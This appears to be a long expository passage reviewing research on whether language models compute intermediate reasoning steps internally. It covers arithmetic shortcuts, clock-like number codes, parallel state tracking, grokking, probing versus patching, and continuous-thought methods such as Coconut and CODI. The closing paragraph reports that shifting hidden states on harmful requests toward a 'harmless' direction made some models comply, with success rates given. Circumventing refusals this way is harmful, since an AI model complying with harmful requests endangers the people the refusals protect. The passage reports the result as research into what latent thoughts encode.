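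The network would probably fail on shuffled equations, because nothing in its training would have taught it to find the order. This is a real limitation in how it finds its inputs, but the patching results show that it computes properly once it has them, so it isn't using a shortcut for the arithmetic.

A shuffled problem is also harder for a transformer. If b=3−a comes before a=6+2 in the list, the network cannot compute b when it reaches b's equation, because the value of a isn't available yet. It has to leave most of the work to the end of the list and do it in the remaining layers. However, this can't be the whole explanation for the poor results. The network trained on shuffled equations did about as badly when the test equations were in forward order, where it could have computed each value in place, so it seems to have learned one method for all orders.

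### More data and earlier training

Additional experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that the failure is less fundamental than it looked. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary text helped, as did using more templates, but doubling the number of layers in a network trained from scratch did not. The next table shows accuracy on five-step problems in random order.

| Network | No subtracted variable | One | Two | Three | Four |
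|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, from scratch | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 24 layers, pretrained on text | 100% | 90% | 83% | 35% | 8% |
| Same, 50,000 templates per length | 100% | 97% | 92% | 70% | 26% |
| Same, 500,000 five-step templates | 100% | 100% | 95% | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained on text | 100% | 89% | 81% | 74% | 61% |

Lin and colleagues consider this the same flaw, since all the networks still do worst when every variable is subtracted. But a network that only chained numbers could not solve 95% of the problems with two subtracted variables. Problems that subtract all four variables are also rare in training. They make up only one in 256 five-step templates, or about 100 of 25,000, 200 of 50,000 and 2,000 of 500,000. As the number of these examples grew, accuracy on such problems rose from 8% to 26% and then 44%.

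It's still odd that a network needs so many examples. If it has learned a general procedure for two subtracted variables in an arbitrary order, it should be able to handle four without much trouble, as the network trained on ordered equations did. The larger networks may have learned something between chaining and a full procedure, such as separate ways to handle the more common patterns.

Patching the pretrained 24-layer network on three-step problems partly supports this. With equations of the form "number + variable", "variable + number" or "variable − number", only the hidden states at the numbers and at the output position affected the answer, as chaining predicts. With "number − variable", the hidden state at the variable affected it too. So the same network seems to use the shortcut of chaining numbers where that works, and the variable's intermediate value where it doesn't.

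### Does the failure occur in large language models?

Lin and colleagues also gave three-step problems to four large models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and told them to answer directly. All intermediate results lay between 0 and 22, so the models didn't need modular arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% on problems with no subtracted variable to about 30% on problems with two.

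Length alone can't explain this, because GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two of them. Notation doesn't explain it either, because accuracy also fell when the researchers rewrote the problems as stories about people's apples. As the number of subtracted variables in these stories rose from zero to one to two, accuracy in forward order fell from 94% to 47% to 28% for GPT-4o and from 98% to 79% to 35% for Claude.

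This is strong evidence that the models' success depended on the form of the problem, but weaker evidence that they chained the numbers. The accuracy figures don't show whether the wrong answers matched those that chaining would give. With small numbers and two subtracted variables, a model could also have computed the first value correctly and then mixed up the order of the second subtraction. The experiment on these models measured only their answers, so it can't distinguish a shortcut from a poorly executed step.

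The results are also old for this field, and there seems to be no published repeat of the test on 2026 models. Newer models do much better on some other arithmetic without written steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 98.5% on four-digit multiplication when answering immediately after seeing ten examples, though selection effects may distort the results for some models in that comparison. We can't infer from this score whether GPT-5.5 could handle subtracted variables in a shuffled list.

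Models have improved more slowly at reasoning without written steps than with them. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a person, and tracks the task length at which models succeed half the time without writing any reasoning. That length has grown about half as fast as the equivalent length for software tasks with written reasoning, which doubled every 182 days. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Some of the paper's questions test factual recall, so the slower trend doesn't reflect better reasoning alone. Still, a 2024 model's score of 30% is a poor guide to what a current model would score.

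### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

A network could carry out every step of a chain of reasoning and still do each calculation by rules of thumb. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models use such rules for arithmetic. They studied single operations such as 226 − 68 in four open models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J), without training them further on arithmetic.

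Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a probe could read the answer at this position with high accuracy only from layer 16 onwards. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. The problem 226 − 68 fits several of these patterns, and each matching neuron raises the score of 158 a little, until 158 scores higher than the other candidates. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

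They sorted the neurons into types automatically, and 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one type of rule. They then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that fitted the rule, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that didn't apply.

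The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons raised the score of the correct answer by less. The errors therefore do not seem to come from too few rules applying. Checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, saved at intervals during its training, suggest that the rules were the main mechanism from early on and grew gradually. There was no sign that they replaced an earlier method, or that the model suddenly switched to a general one.

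Two features of the study limit its conclusions about algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues defined the rule types by looking for patterns that people can recognize, and they counted a neuron as a match if the overlap passed a threshold of 0.6. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they never get the separate digits that the schoolbook method needs. The researchers accept that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

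### Addition on a set of clocks

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined almost the same models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) but reached a very different conclusion. They argue that the models add two numbers below 100 with a single method, which they call the Clock algorithm.

In their account, a model represents a number a by the number itself along with its position on several circles:

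a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A circle with T = 10 is like a clock with ten positions, which give the last digit. Together with the straight line for a, the circles form a shape that the researchers call a helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each clock. For 36 + 59, the angles on the ten-position clock are 216° for the 6 and 324° for the 9. They add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 5. On the hundred-position clock, 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95.

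They checked whether GPT-J uses this code by patching. Instead of the model's real hidden state for a number, they inserted one calculated from the nine-term formula. At the best layer, this had 86% of the effect of inserting the real state, compared with 37% for an ordinary polynomial with the same number of terms. They then found the same code for the sum at the last position. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to that position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the code for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

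Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs turn the codes for a and b into the code for a+b. They suspect that the network uses identities such as cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but the MLPs might instead approximate the result with many small rules, which would then produce the helix.

Both studies find that a small share of neurons does most of the computation and that these neurons respond to regular patterns in the numbers. They differ on whether the patterns are unrelated rules or parts of one code. For example, Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that responds to even numbers as a heuristic, but one would also expect a neuron that reads the two-position clock to respond to even numbers.

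The patching results on addition favour a common code. A nine-term formula for the sum could replace much of the hidden state, which would be surprising if each neuron promoted answers independently. The evidence is weaker for other tasks. The helix did worse than a generic statistical fit of the same size on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. It also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, which got 98% of the additions right, than in GPT-J and Pythia, which got 80.5% and 77.2%. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods a model combines.

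Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to combine methods in this way when it adds, using a rough estimate of the sum and a table of last digits. Lindsey and colleagues found that it also uses the table outside arithmetic prompts. The feature for "6 plus 9" is active when the model predicts the year of a volume of the journal *Polymer*, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the first volume ends in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

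A person who adds long numbers on paper also relies on a memorized table of single-digit sums, but we don't call the whole procedure a shortcut, because it combines those sums into a method that works on new problems. The account of Haiku does have a weakness. *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's companion paper on the method, explains that the researchers trace pathways in a replacement model, in which more interpretable components imitate the original MLPs. Changing features in the original model, as in the journal example, is therefore better evidence than the traced pathways alone.

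Llama 3.1 8B also reuses its addition mechanism. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons that the model uses for questions about months, days and hours. A small network trained only on sums that wrap around can compute them in one step, but Llama takes two. To find the month six months after August, it first adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. No month has the number 14, so this value is hard to explain as a by-product of the question or the answer.

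A mechanism that works across several subjects and produces a value for a later step is more than a rule for familiar problems. But the study established it in only one model and for only three kinds of cycle, and left out backward questions, such as which month comes four months before July. It is still unknown whether the same neurons handle subtraction, where Lin and colleagues' networks made mistakes.

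## The view that models learn a different but exact procedure

A network that doesn't carry out the written steps may still use another method that is just as reliable. The small multiplication model that adds by columns instead of rows differs only slightly from the written method, since both use the same digit products. On other tasks, the network's method can differ much more and need far fewer sequential steps.

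### The parity of eight bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The obvious way to find it is to start at 0, read the string from left to right, and flip the result at every 1. For 10110110 this takes eight steps, one per bit, and each step depends on the result of the previous one.

| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
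| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One can also combine neighbours, writing 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. This takes three rounds.

| Round | Values |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 |

Both methods give 1, because the string has five 1s. But the tree never computes the parity of the first three, five, six or seven bits. For example, the 0 in round 1 is the parity of only the third and fourth bits.

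### Why a tree works for other processes

Parity is the simplest example of a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ).

Here qₜ is the state after t inputs, σₜ is the input at step t, and δ is the rule for updating the state. For example, suppose a lift serves floors 0, 1 and 2, and stays put if someone sends it up from the top or down from the bottom. To know its floor after the fifth instruction, we seem to need its floor after the fourth.

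Liu and colleagues get around this with a tree that combines instructions instead of floors. "Up" takes floors 0, 1 and 2 to floors 1, 2 and 2. "Down" takes them to 0, 0 and 1. "Up, then down" therefore takes them to 0, 1 and 1, which we can work out without knowing where the lift is. The result is also a list of three floors, so we can combine it with other instructions in the same way, grouping them however we like as long as we keep their order.

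With this construction, a transformer can exactly reproduce T steps of any automaton using a number of layers proportional to log T. This is well within Liu and colleagues' definition, which requires o(T) layers (the number of layers divided by T must shrink towards zero as T grows). They prove that even fewer layers are enough for many automata.

| Automaton | Layers that suffice for T steps |
|---|---|
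| Any automaton | Proportional to log T |
| Any "solvable" automaton with Q states | Proportional to Q² log Q, however large T is |
| A lift with any number of floors | 2, in a slightly modified transformer |
| Parity | 1 |

An automaton is solvable if one can break it down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that an input can overwrite, arranged so that each part feeds only later ones. An automaton that tracks shuffles of four objects is solvable, but one that tracks shuffles of five isn't. The construction keeps depth constant, but its width grows exponentially with the number of states.

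A transformer needs only two layers to track the lift, because nothing before the lift was last at the top or bottom affects where it is now. One layer adds up the moves, and the other finds that last time. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) attributes much of transformers' success at tracking states to tricks like this. A transformer can re-examine its whole input, so it can often look up what it needs instead of carrying a state along.

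### What training finds

A proof that a solution exists doesn't show that training will find it, so Liu and colleagues trained networks similar to GPT-2 on 19 automata. The networks had 1 to 16 layers, and the sequences were 100 inputs long. Each network saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10³⁰ that are possible even with only two input symbols. For every automaton, at some depth the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right.

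| Automaton | Constant depth possible? | Best, 2 layers | Best, 8 layers | Best, 16 layers | Median, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift with nine floors | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | Yes | 99.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Even shuffles of four objects | Yes | 35.4% | 98.0% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Even shuffles of five objects | Probably not | 23.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All shuffles of five objects | Probably not | 11.8% | 51.8% | 99.9% | 99.1% |

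(An even shuffle is one that takes an even number of swaps.)

Sixteen layers can't work through 100 steps one at a time, so these networks must have found a more parallel procedure. But the results match the theory only loosely. The networks needed more layers for even shuffles of four objects than for even shuffles of five, the reverse of what the theory suggests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger automaton, the one for five objects, may give the network more informative targets to learn from. Luck also mattered, since the median 8-layer network got only 85% on parity, where guessing gives 50%.

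The networks also had more help than a model trained only on questions and answers, because their training targets included the state after every input. When Liu and colleagues hid most of these states, the networks' accuracy on shuffles of five objects fell, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, still learned the task. So intermediate states may be important for learning a parallel solution even if the finished network doesn't compute them in order.

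Accuracy alone doesn't show which method a network learned. For the lift, the attention patterns matched the two-part method, with some heads spreading their attention evenly and others picking out the last visit to the top or bottom. Liu and colleagues didn't claim such a match for the other automata.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, went further with shuffles by predicting the probing and patching results each method should produce. If a network applies one shuffle per layer, a probe for the current order of the objects should succeed at one more position with each layer. If it uses a tree, each layer doubles the number of shuffles it has combined, so the number of positions where the probe succeeds should grow exponentially. The methods also differ in how many of the input's hidden states researchers must patch at each layer to change the answer.

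Li and colleagues found that networks of several sizes and architectures, with and without earlier training on text, used trees, and they found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Some networks first worked out whether the combined shuffle was even or odd, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects, and then used a tree for the rest. This variant seems harder to learn robustly and sometimes did worse on long sequences. Chance largely determined which method a network learned, but the researchers could steer it towards either method with an intermediate training task. We still don't have a general account of when training favours a tree, a constant-depth trick or a sequential method. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) leaves this question open.

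### Rare counts

The one-layer method for parity uses attention to count the 1s and an MLP to convert the count to "odd" or "even". The MLP has no built-in operation for telling odd from even, so it has to learn the right output for each count. This suggests that a network that computes parity by counting will fail on counts that were rare in training.

Liu and colleagues tested this with strings of 40 random bits, which usually contain around 20 1s. When they made 1s much more or less common, accuracy dropped sharply, although the strings were no longer than before. The errors were concentrated on strings with unusual numbers of 1s. The LSTM, which updates its state bit by bit, made no errors.

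The network was less accurate on low counts than on high counts, even though it saw many low counts near the start of strings because it had to give the parity after every bit. Liu and colleagues suspect that it learned to associate low counts with early positions. Shifting the positions at random during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts, which fits this explanation.

Making the network write down each state and biasing its attention towards recent tokens also fixed the problem. Writing alone isn't enough to force a sequential method, because the network can still count without using what it wrote. With both changes, it learned to update the parity one bit at a time and handled unusual strings, but it lost the speed of the parallel method.

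### A proof that training can internalize a tree

Huang and colleagues proved their result about internalizing written steps for a harder version of parity, in which only k of the n bits count and the network isn't told which. Their experiment used 16 of 30 bits, which allows about 145 million possible sets. A guess that includes 15 of the right bits and misses one does no better than chance, so training gets no signal from a nearly correct guess. An earlier theorem shows that, without intermediate steps, gradient-based training can't learn the task from a number of examples polynomial in n.

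Training blanks out a whole level of the tree at a time, so it takes log₂ k stages rather than the k − 1 needed to remove the steps one by one. By the theorem, a network with log₂ k layers will, with high probability, learn the task from slightly more than n² examples per stage, with an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The proof works because each layer only has to learn which two positions to average. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, the parity of two bits is their product. Attention can't multiply the bits, but it can average them, and their average is 1, 0 or −1. A fixed function then turns 0 into −1 and both 1 and −1 into 1, which gives the product.

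At the start of a stage, attention is spread evenly. The gradient is largest for the two correct positions, so a single large update, rounded to whole numbers, puts nearly all the attention on them. Later updates to that layer are so small that they round to zero.

Huang and colleagues make strong assumptions. They fix which layer handles which level, train only the attention weights, and use the fixed function in place of an MLP. They needed these restrictions to make the mathematics manageable, and they acknowledge that ordinary language tasks don't come with a ready-made tree.

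The result supports the idea that steps can move inside a network, but it is weaker evidence that networks discover parallel methods, since the text already contained the tree. The network couldn't have learned to count instead, because its fixed function only works on two values at a time. A transformer of constant depth can compute parity without written steps, so the steps in Huang and colleagues' training help the network learn the task but aren't needed for the computation itself. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that transformers can learn the harder task of tracking shuffles, but only while they keep writing their steps.

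### An algorithm that nobody taught

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) report a clearer case of discovery in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 17 (130 − 113). The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with only their answers. The network quickly got these pairs right, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the others right. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

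The network had learned to add by rotation, much like the clocks in the larger language models. It places the number a on a circle at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. On the circle with k = 14, the number 60 is at position 49 of 113 (14 × 60 = 840, which leaves 49) and 70 is at position 76. Adding these positions gives 125, or 12 after a full turn, which is the position of 17 (60 + 70 − 113). Because positions wrap around the circle, there is no separate step that subtracts 113.

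The attention and MLP layers compute the cosine and sine of wₖ(a + b) from those of a and b, using standard trigonometric identities. The output layer then scores every candidate answer c roughly as

score(c) = Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With one circle, the next-best candidate would score 0.998, too close to 1 to tell apart reliably. This network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer, 17, scores 5, while 25, its neighbour on the first circle, scores about 1.4.

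Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the computation, and found that the network depends on these cosines and sines and on little else. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced its loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the cosines and sines, the network did worse than random guessing.

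Rotation isn't the only exact method for this task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes an alternative nicknamed "pizza" and notes that a network can hold several methods at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) says the training settings can affect which one a network learns. But the general approach also appears elsewhere. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), for example, an image generator learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

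*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a network trained to multiply modulo a prime does so by adding exponents. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Earlier analyses found that networks used nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a less orderly method. The paper argues that those analyses used the wrong kind of frequency analysis. When the analysis orders numbers by exponent instead of size, a few frequencies are enough to describe what the network does.

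Cases like this make the view hard to refute, since its supporters can always claim that a network uses an exact procedure nobody has found yet. It seems reasonable to believe the claim only where someone has written the procedure down and tested it by changing the network.

### What separates a procedure from a lookup table?

If any exact method counts as reasoning, a complete table of answers seems to count too, since it would always be right. It would also need only one round. Liu and colleagues point out that a shallow network could in principle memorize the result for every sequence, but it would have to be exceptionally wide. A table for the parity of 100 bits would need 2^100 entries, while a procedure that reads the bits in order only has to keep track of the parity so far, which takes one bit.

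| Method | Entries to store |
|---|---|
| A table of all answers | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Counting, then looking up the count | 101 |
| A tree | 4, used 99 times |

A description can only stay this small if it uses some regularity in the problem.

For a trained network, we can't measure the description by counting weights. The network that adds modulo 113 has over 200,000 weights, enough to store a table of all 12,769 sums, and it began by memorizing its training pairs. The circles developed over roughly the next 8,000 passes, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Training included weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, and the circles need smaller weights than the memorized answers do. The memorized part then faded, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) likewise attributes the change to the memorized solution being more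 complex. The network never generalized without weight decay or a similar pressure.

The important quantity is therefore the size of the part the network relies on, and measuring it takes the kind of analysis that Nanda and colleagues did. Testing the network on unseen inputs is simpler. A table built from 30% of the pairs has no entry for the rest, and guessing would get one in 113 of those right, but the network got almost all of them right.

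The two tests don't always agree. A network that counts needs a table of only 41 entries to handle every string of up to 40 bits, far fewer than the number of strings, so it would easily pass the first test. But training fills in each entry separately and rarely updates some of them, so the network can still get the parity of an unusual string wrong.

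## Whether a value that can be read out is a value the model uses

Merin's probe could read an unnamed country at a position where the model did not use it. So when a probe finds 48 inside a network that is multiplying 12 by 34, the finding supports the view that the steps have moved inside the network only if the network then adds the 48 to 360.

### What a probe can and can't show

Take the problem E=8, D=E−5, C=D+2, and suppose a probe predicts the value of D, which is 3, from the hidden state at the last token. The network may have computed the 3. It may also have copied the 8 and the 5 to that position and left the subtraction to the probe. Even a linear probe can subtract. If a hidden state contains two numbers a and b, the probe can score each candidate k as

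score(k) = 2k(a − b) − k²,

which is highest when k equals a − b. With a = 8 and b = 5, the candidates 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check on how much a probe learns by itself. Its example is a probe that predicts a word's part of speech. In the control task, each word instead gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to store these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe's success on the real task is weak evidence of what the network stores.

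A control task would not show that the probe, rather than the network, did the subtraction. A linear probe can subtract but can't memorize an arbitrary table of labels for pairs of numbers, so it would do well on the real task and badly on the control. Even if the network did compute the value, later layers may ignore it. For example, a probe may well be able to read Texas from a hidden state that represents Dallas, even when the question has nothing to do with states.

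A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model doesn't compute a value, because each probe covers only one layer and one position. Lin and colleagues' network kept its running result near the end of each equation, so a probe at the last token could have missed most of the results. The researcher may also look for the wrong value, such as a row total in a network that multiplies by columns, or use a linear probe for a value that the network stores nonlinearly.

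Interventions such as activation patching directly test whether the model uses a value, though their results can mislead too. If the answer changes to something other than the predicted one, the intervention may only have damaged the network. If the answer doesn't change, the network may have a second copy of the value elsewhere.

### A prompted model and a trained one

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, used probes to compare two models on chains of three to five equations like the one above, with all values between 0 and 19. One was Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model with 80 layers, which Yu told to answer directly. The other was a 32-layer Mistral 7B that Deng and colleagues had trained on grade-school word problems with stepwise internalization. For every layer and every step, Yu trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden states from 1,600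 problems and tested it on 400 others.

In Qwen, the first and last results were readable in the later layers, but the intermediate results were barely readable, especially in longer problems. In Mistral, each result became readable just after the one before it. The steps also came in later layers when problems were longer. The second result started to become readable at layer 20 in three-step problems and at layer 23 in four-step ones. In five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before it reached the fourth and fifth results.

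Yu concludes that the trained model calculates step by step, while the prompted one may guess the answer from experience. But the prompted model was far more accurate.

| Form of the problem | Qwen, 3 steps | Qwen, 4 steps | Qwen, 5 steps | Mistral, 3 steps | Mistral, 4 steps | Mistral, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations in order | 99.8% | 83.2% | 65.2% | 78.2% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| Order reversed | 89.0% | 41.9% | 14.9% | 13.7% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
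| All values divided by 10 | 90.1% | 80.5% | 59.1% | 10.0% | 15.2% | 5.4% |

The table shows that a model can answer well without steps that can be read out at the last token. It doesn't show that internalization makes a model worse, because Qwen has ten times as many parameters.

The Mistral result is the more convincing of the two because the values became readable one after another across the layers. If the last token had held all the numbers and the probes had done the arithmetic, every result should have become readable at about the same layer. Still, Yu used neither a control task nor an intervention, so we don't know whether Mistral needed the values the probes found.

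The result for Qwen has at least two other explanations. None of the equations subtracts a variable, so Qwen could chain the numbers (8−5+2+5−1 = 9) without needing a middle value, like the network that Lin and colleagues trained on shuffled equations. Or Qwen could compute each value as it reads the equation, at positions where Yu didn't look. The second explanation better fits the drop from 65% to 15% on reversed five-step problems, since chaining should work with the equations in any order.

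### Continuous thoughts

Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a transformer send a value from its top layer back to the bottom without writing a token. The model takes the top-layer hidden state at one position and uses it directly as the input vector at the next:

input at position k + 1 = top-layer hidden state at position k.

Such a vector is called a continuous thought. Each one gives the model another pass through its layers, so a model with six thoughts can do far more sequential computation than one that answers immediately. A thought also doesn't have to stand for a single word, and Coconut's inventors claim that it can represent several possible next steps at once, as in a breadth-first search.

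Training resembles stepwise internalization, except that thoughts replace the deleted steps (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Do Latent Tokens Think?*). The loss does not specify what a thought should contain.

CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives somewhat more guidance. The same model learns to answer in two ways, once with written steps and once with a fixed number of thoughts. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, train it with a sum of three losses:

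L = L_written + L_answer + |h_written − h_thoughts|.

Training uses three losses. The first is on the written steps and their answer, and the second is on the answer after the thoughts. The third compares the hidden states of the two versions at the token just before the answer, and it adjusts only the version with thoughts. Training therefore pushes the thoughts to leave the model in the same state as the written steps would, but it doesn't assign a particular step to each thought.

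### Two steps in a small network

Liang and Pan trained a three-layer CODI network with six thoughts on a chain of multiplications:

s₁ = x₁, and sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1 (modulo 50).

For the inputs 7, 4 and 9, s₂ is 7×4+1 = 29, and the answer s₃ is 29×9+1 = 262, which leaves a remainder of 12. The middle value s₂ has the same role as a bridge entity, and the researchers call it a bridge state.

A linear probe could read s₂ at all six thoughts with close to 100% accuracy, but the last input, x₃, was not readable there. It went directly to the token before the answer, where the network combined it with s₂.

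To test whether the network uses s₂, they took pairs of problems with the same x₃ but a different s₂, and copied the hidden state at one position from one problem into the other. If the network uses s₂, replacing 29 with 30 in the example should change the answer to 21, the remainder from 30×9+1 = 271. In a separate test, they blocked the answer position from attending to the thoughts and the markers around them, leaving one position open at a time. Blocking all of these positions reduced accuracy from 100% to 3.8%.

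| Position | Accuracy when only this position stays visible | Answer changes as predicted after a swap here |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Thought 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Thought 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Thought 3 | 94% | not reported |
| Thought 4 | 80% | not reported |
| Thought 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Thought 6 | 28% | 0% |
| End marker | 4% | 0% |

The swaps change most answers to the predicted value, so the network does use s₂. A probe alone can't show this, because the probe reads s₂ almost perfectly from the fifth and sixth thoughts, where changing s₂ barely affects the answer.

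These later copies still carry usable information, since the model gets 47% of problems right when the answer position has access only to the fifth thought. A swap there probably fails because the answer position can still read the old value from the earlier thoughts. An early swap works better because each thought feeds the next, so the new value spreads. This also explains the result for the start marker, since the network builds the first thought from it even though the answer position hardly uses it directly.

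In most runs with three multiplications, the first middle value was readable early in the thoughts and the second near the end marker, and patching had its effects in the same places. In some runs, only the second value was readable.

### Why the chain gets shorter

In problems with four or more multiplications, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last value before the answer, and sometimes the last two. With five multiplications, for example, s₄ appeared in the early thoughts and s₅ in the late ones, but s₂ and s₃ were missing. The same happened with 31 multiplications. At that length, adding more thoughts (up to 20) or more layers (up to seven) did not make the missing values readable.

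The task itself partly explains how a network could find s₅ without the values that lead up to it. If an input is 10, the state s becomes 10s+1 modulo 50, which can only be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41. The values 4, 9 and 29 all lead to 41, so after this step it no longer matters which of them the network had. In general, an input x merges values in groups of gcd(x, 50), the largest number that divides both x and 50. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and therefore merge values. The chance that none of the last three inputs merges values is about 7%.

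With a prime modulus such as 41, no input merges different values, so every earlier value still matters. The next table gives accuracy on problems of up to 32 inputs.

| Modulus | Inputs that merge values | Written steps | CODI | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0% | 100.0% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 49 | 13% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 46 | 51% | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 59% | 100.0% | 44.0% | 25.8% |
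| 48 | 66% | 100.0% | 91.1% | 45.6% |

(Modulus 46 is harder than its 51% suggests because nearly all of those inputs merge values only in pairs.)

At modulus 41, even the last value before the answer could no longer be read out. So the CODI network does well on long chains mainly when most of the chain no longer affects the answer. Ignoring earlier values is exact in those cases. Otherwise it's a shortcut, and the 44% accuracy at modulus 50 suggests that earlier values often still matter.

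CODI's limit of three steps also depends on the task. Liang and Pan used another task with 50 states, in which each step looks up the next state in one of eight fixed tables. When some of the tables merged states, they could read every intermediate value of a four-step problem from the network. When no table merged states, the readable trace disappeared on long problems, as it had with prime moduli.

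Training on written steps mattered more than matching hidden states. Without the third loss, which matches hidden states, the last intermediate value was still readable on long problems, but it was not when the researchers also removed the loss on written steps. Yet in an ordinary three-layer network trained only on answers, every intermediate value was readable at the next input on problems with five multiplications. Almost none were readable in a five-layer version, so whether a network learns to compute the steps may have little to do with how many layers it has.

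### Larger models

Evidence from larger language models suggests the opposite. Zhang and colleagues trained four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to use five Coconut thoughts. They then gave each model the thoughts it had produced for one question while it answered another, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. They did the same with written steps.

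| Model | Accuracy with written steps, before and after swap | Answers changed | Accuracy with thoughts, before and after swap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

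In another test, they shifted the model's states on harmful requests in the direction that a probe associated with harmless ones, to see whether the model would then comply. Shifting the written steps worked in 50% of cases for Llama 3 and 58% for Llama 2, while shifting Coconut's thoughts worked in 5% and 0%. For Qwen, the rates were 12% for the written steps and 10% for the thoughts. They conclude that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders that don't encode reasoning.

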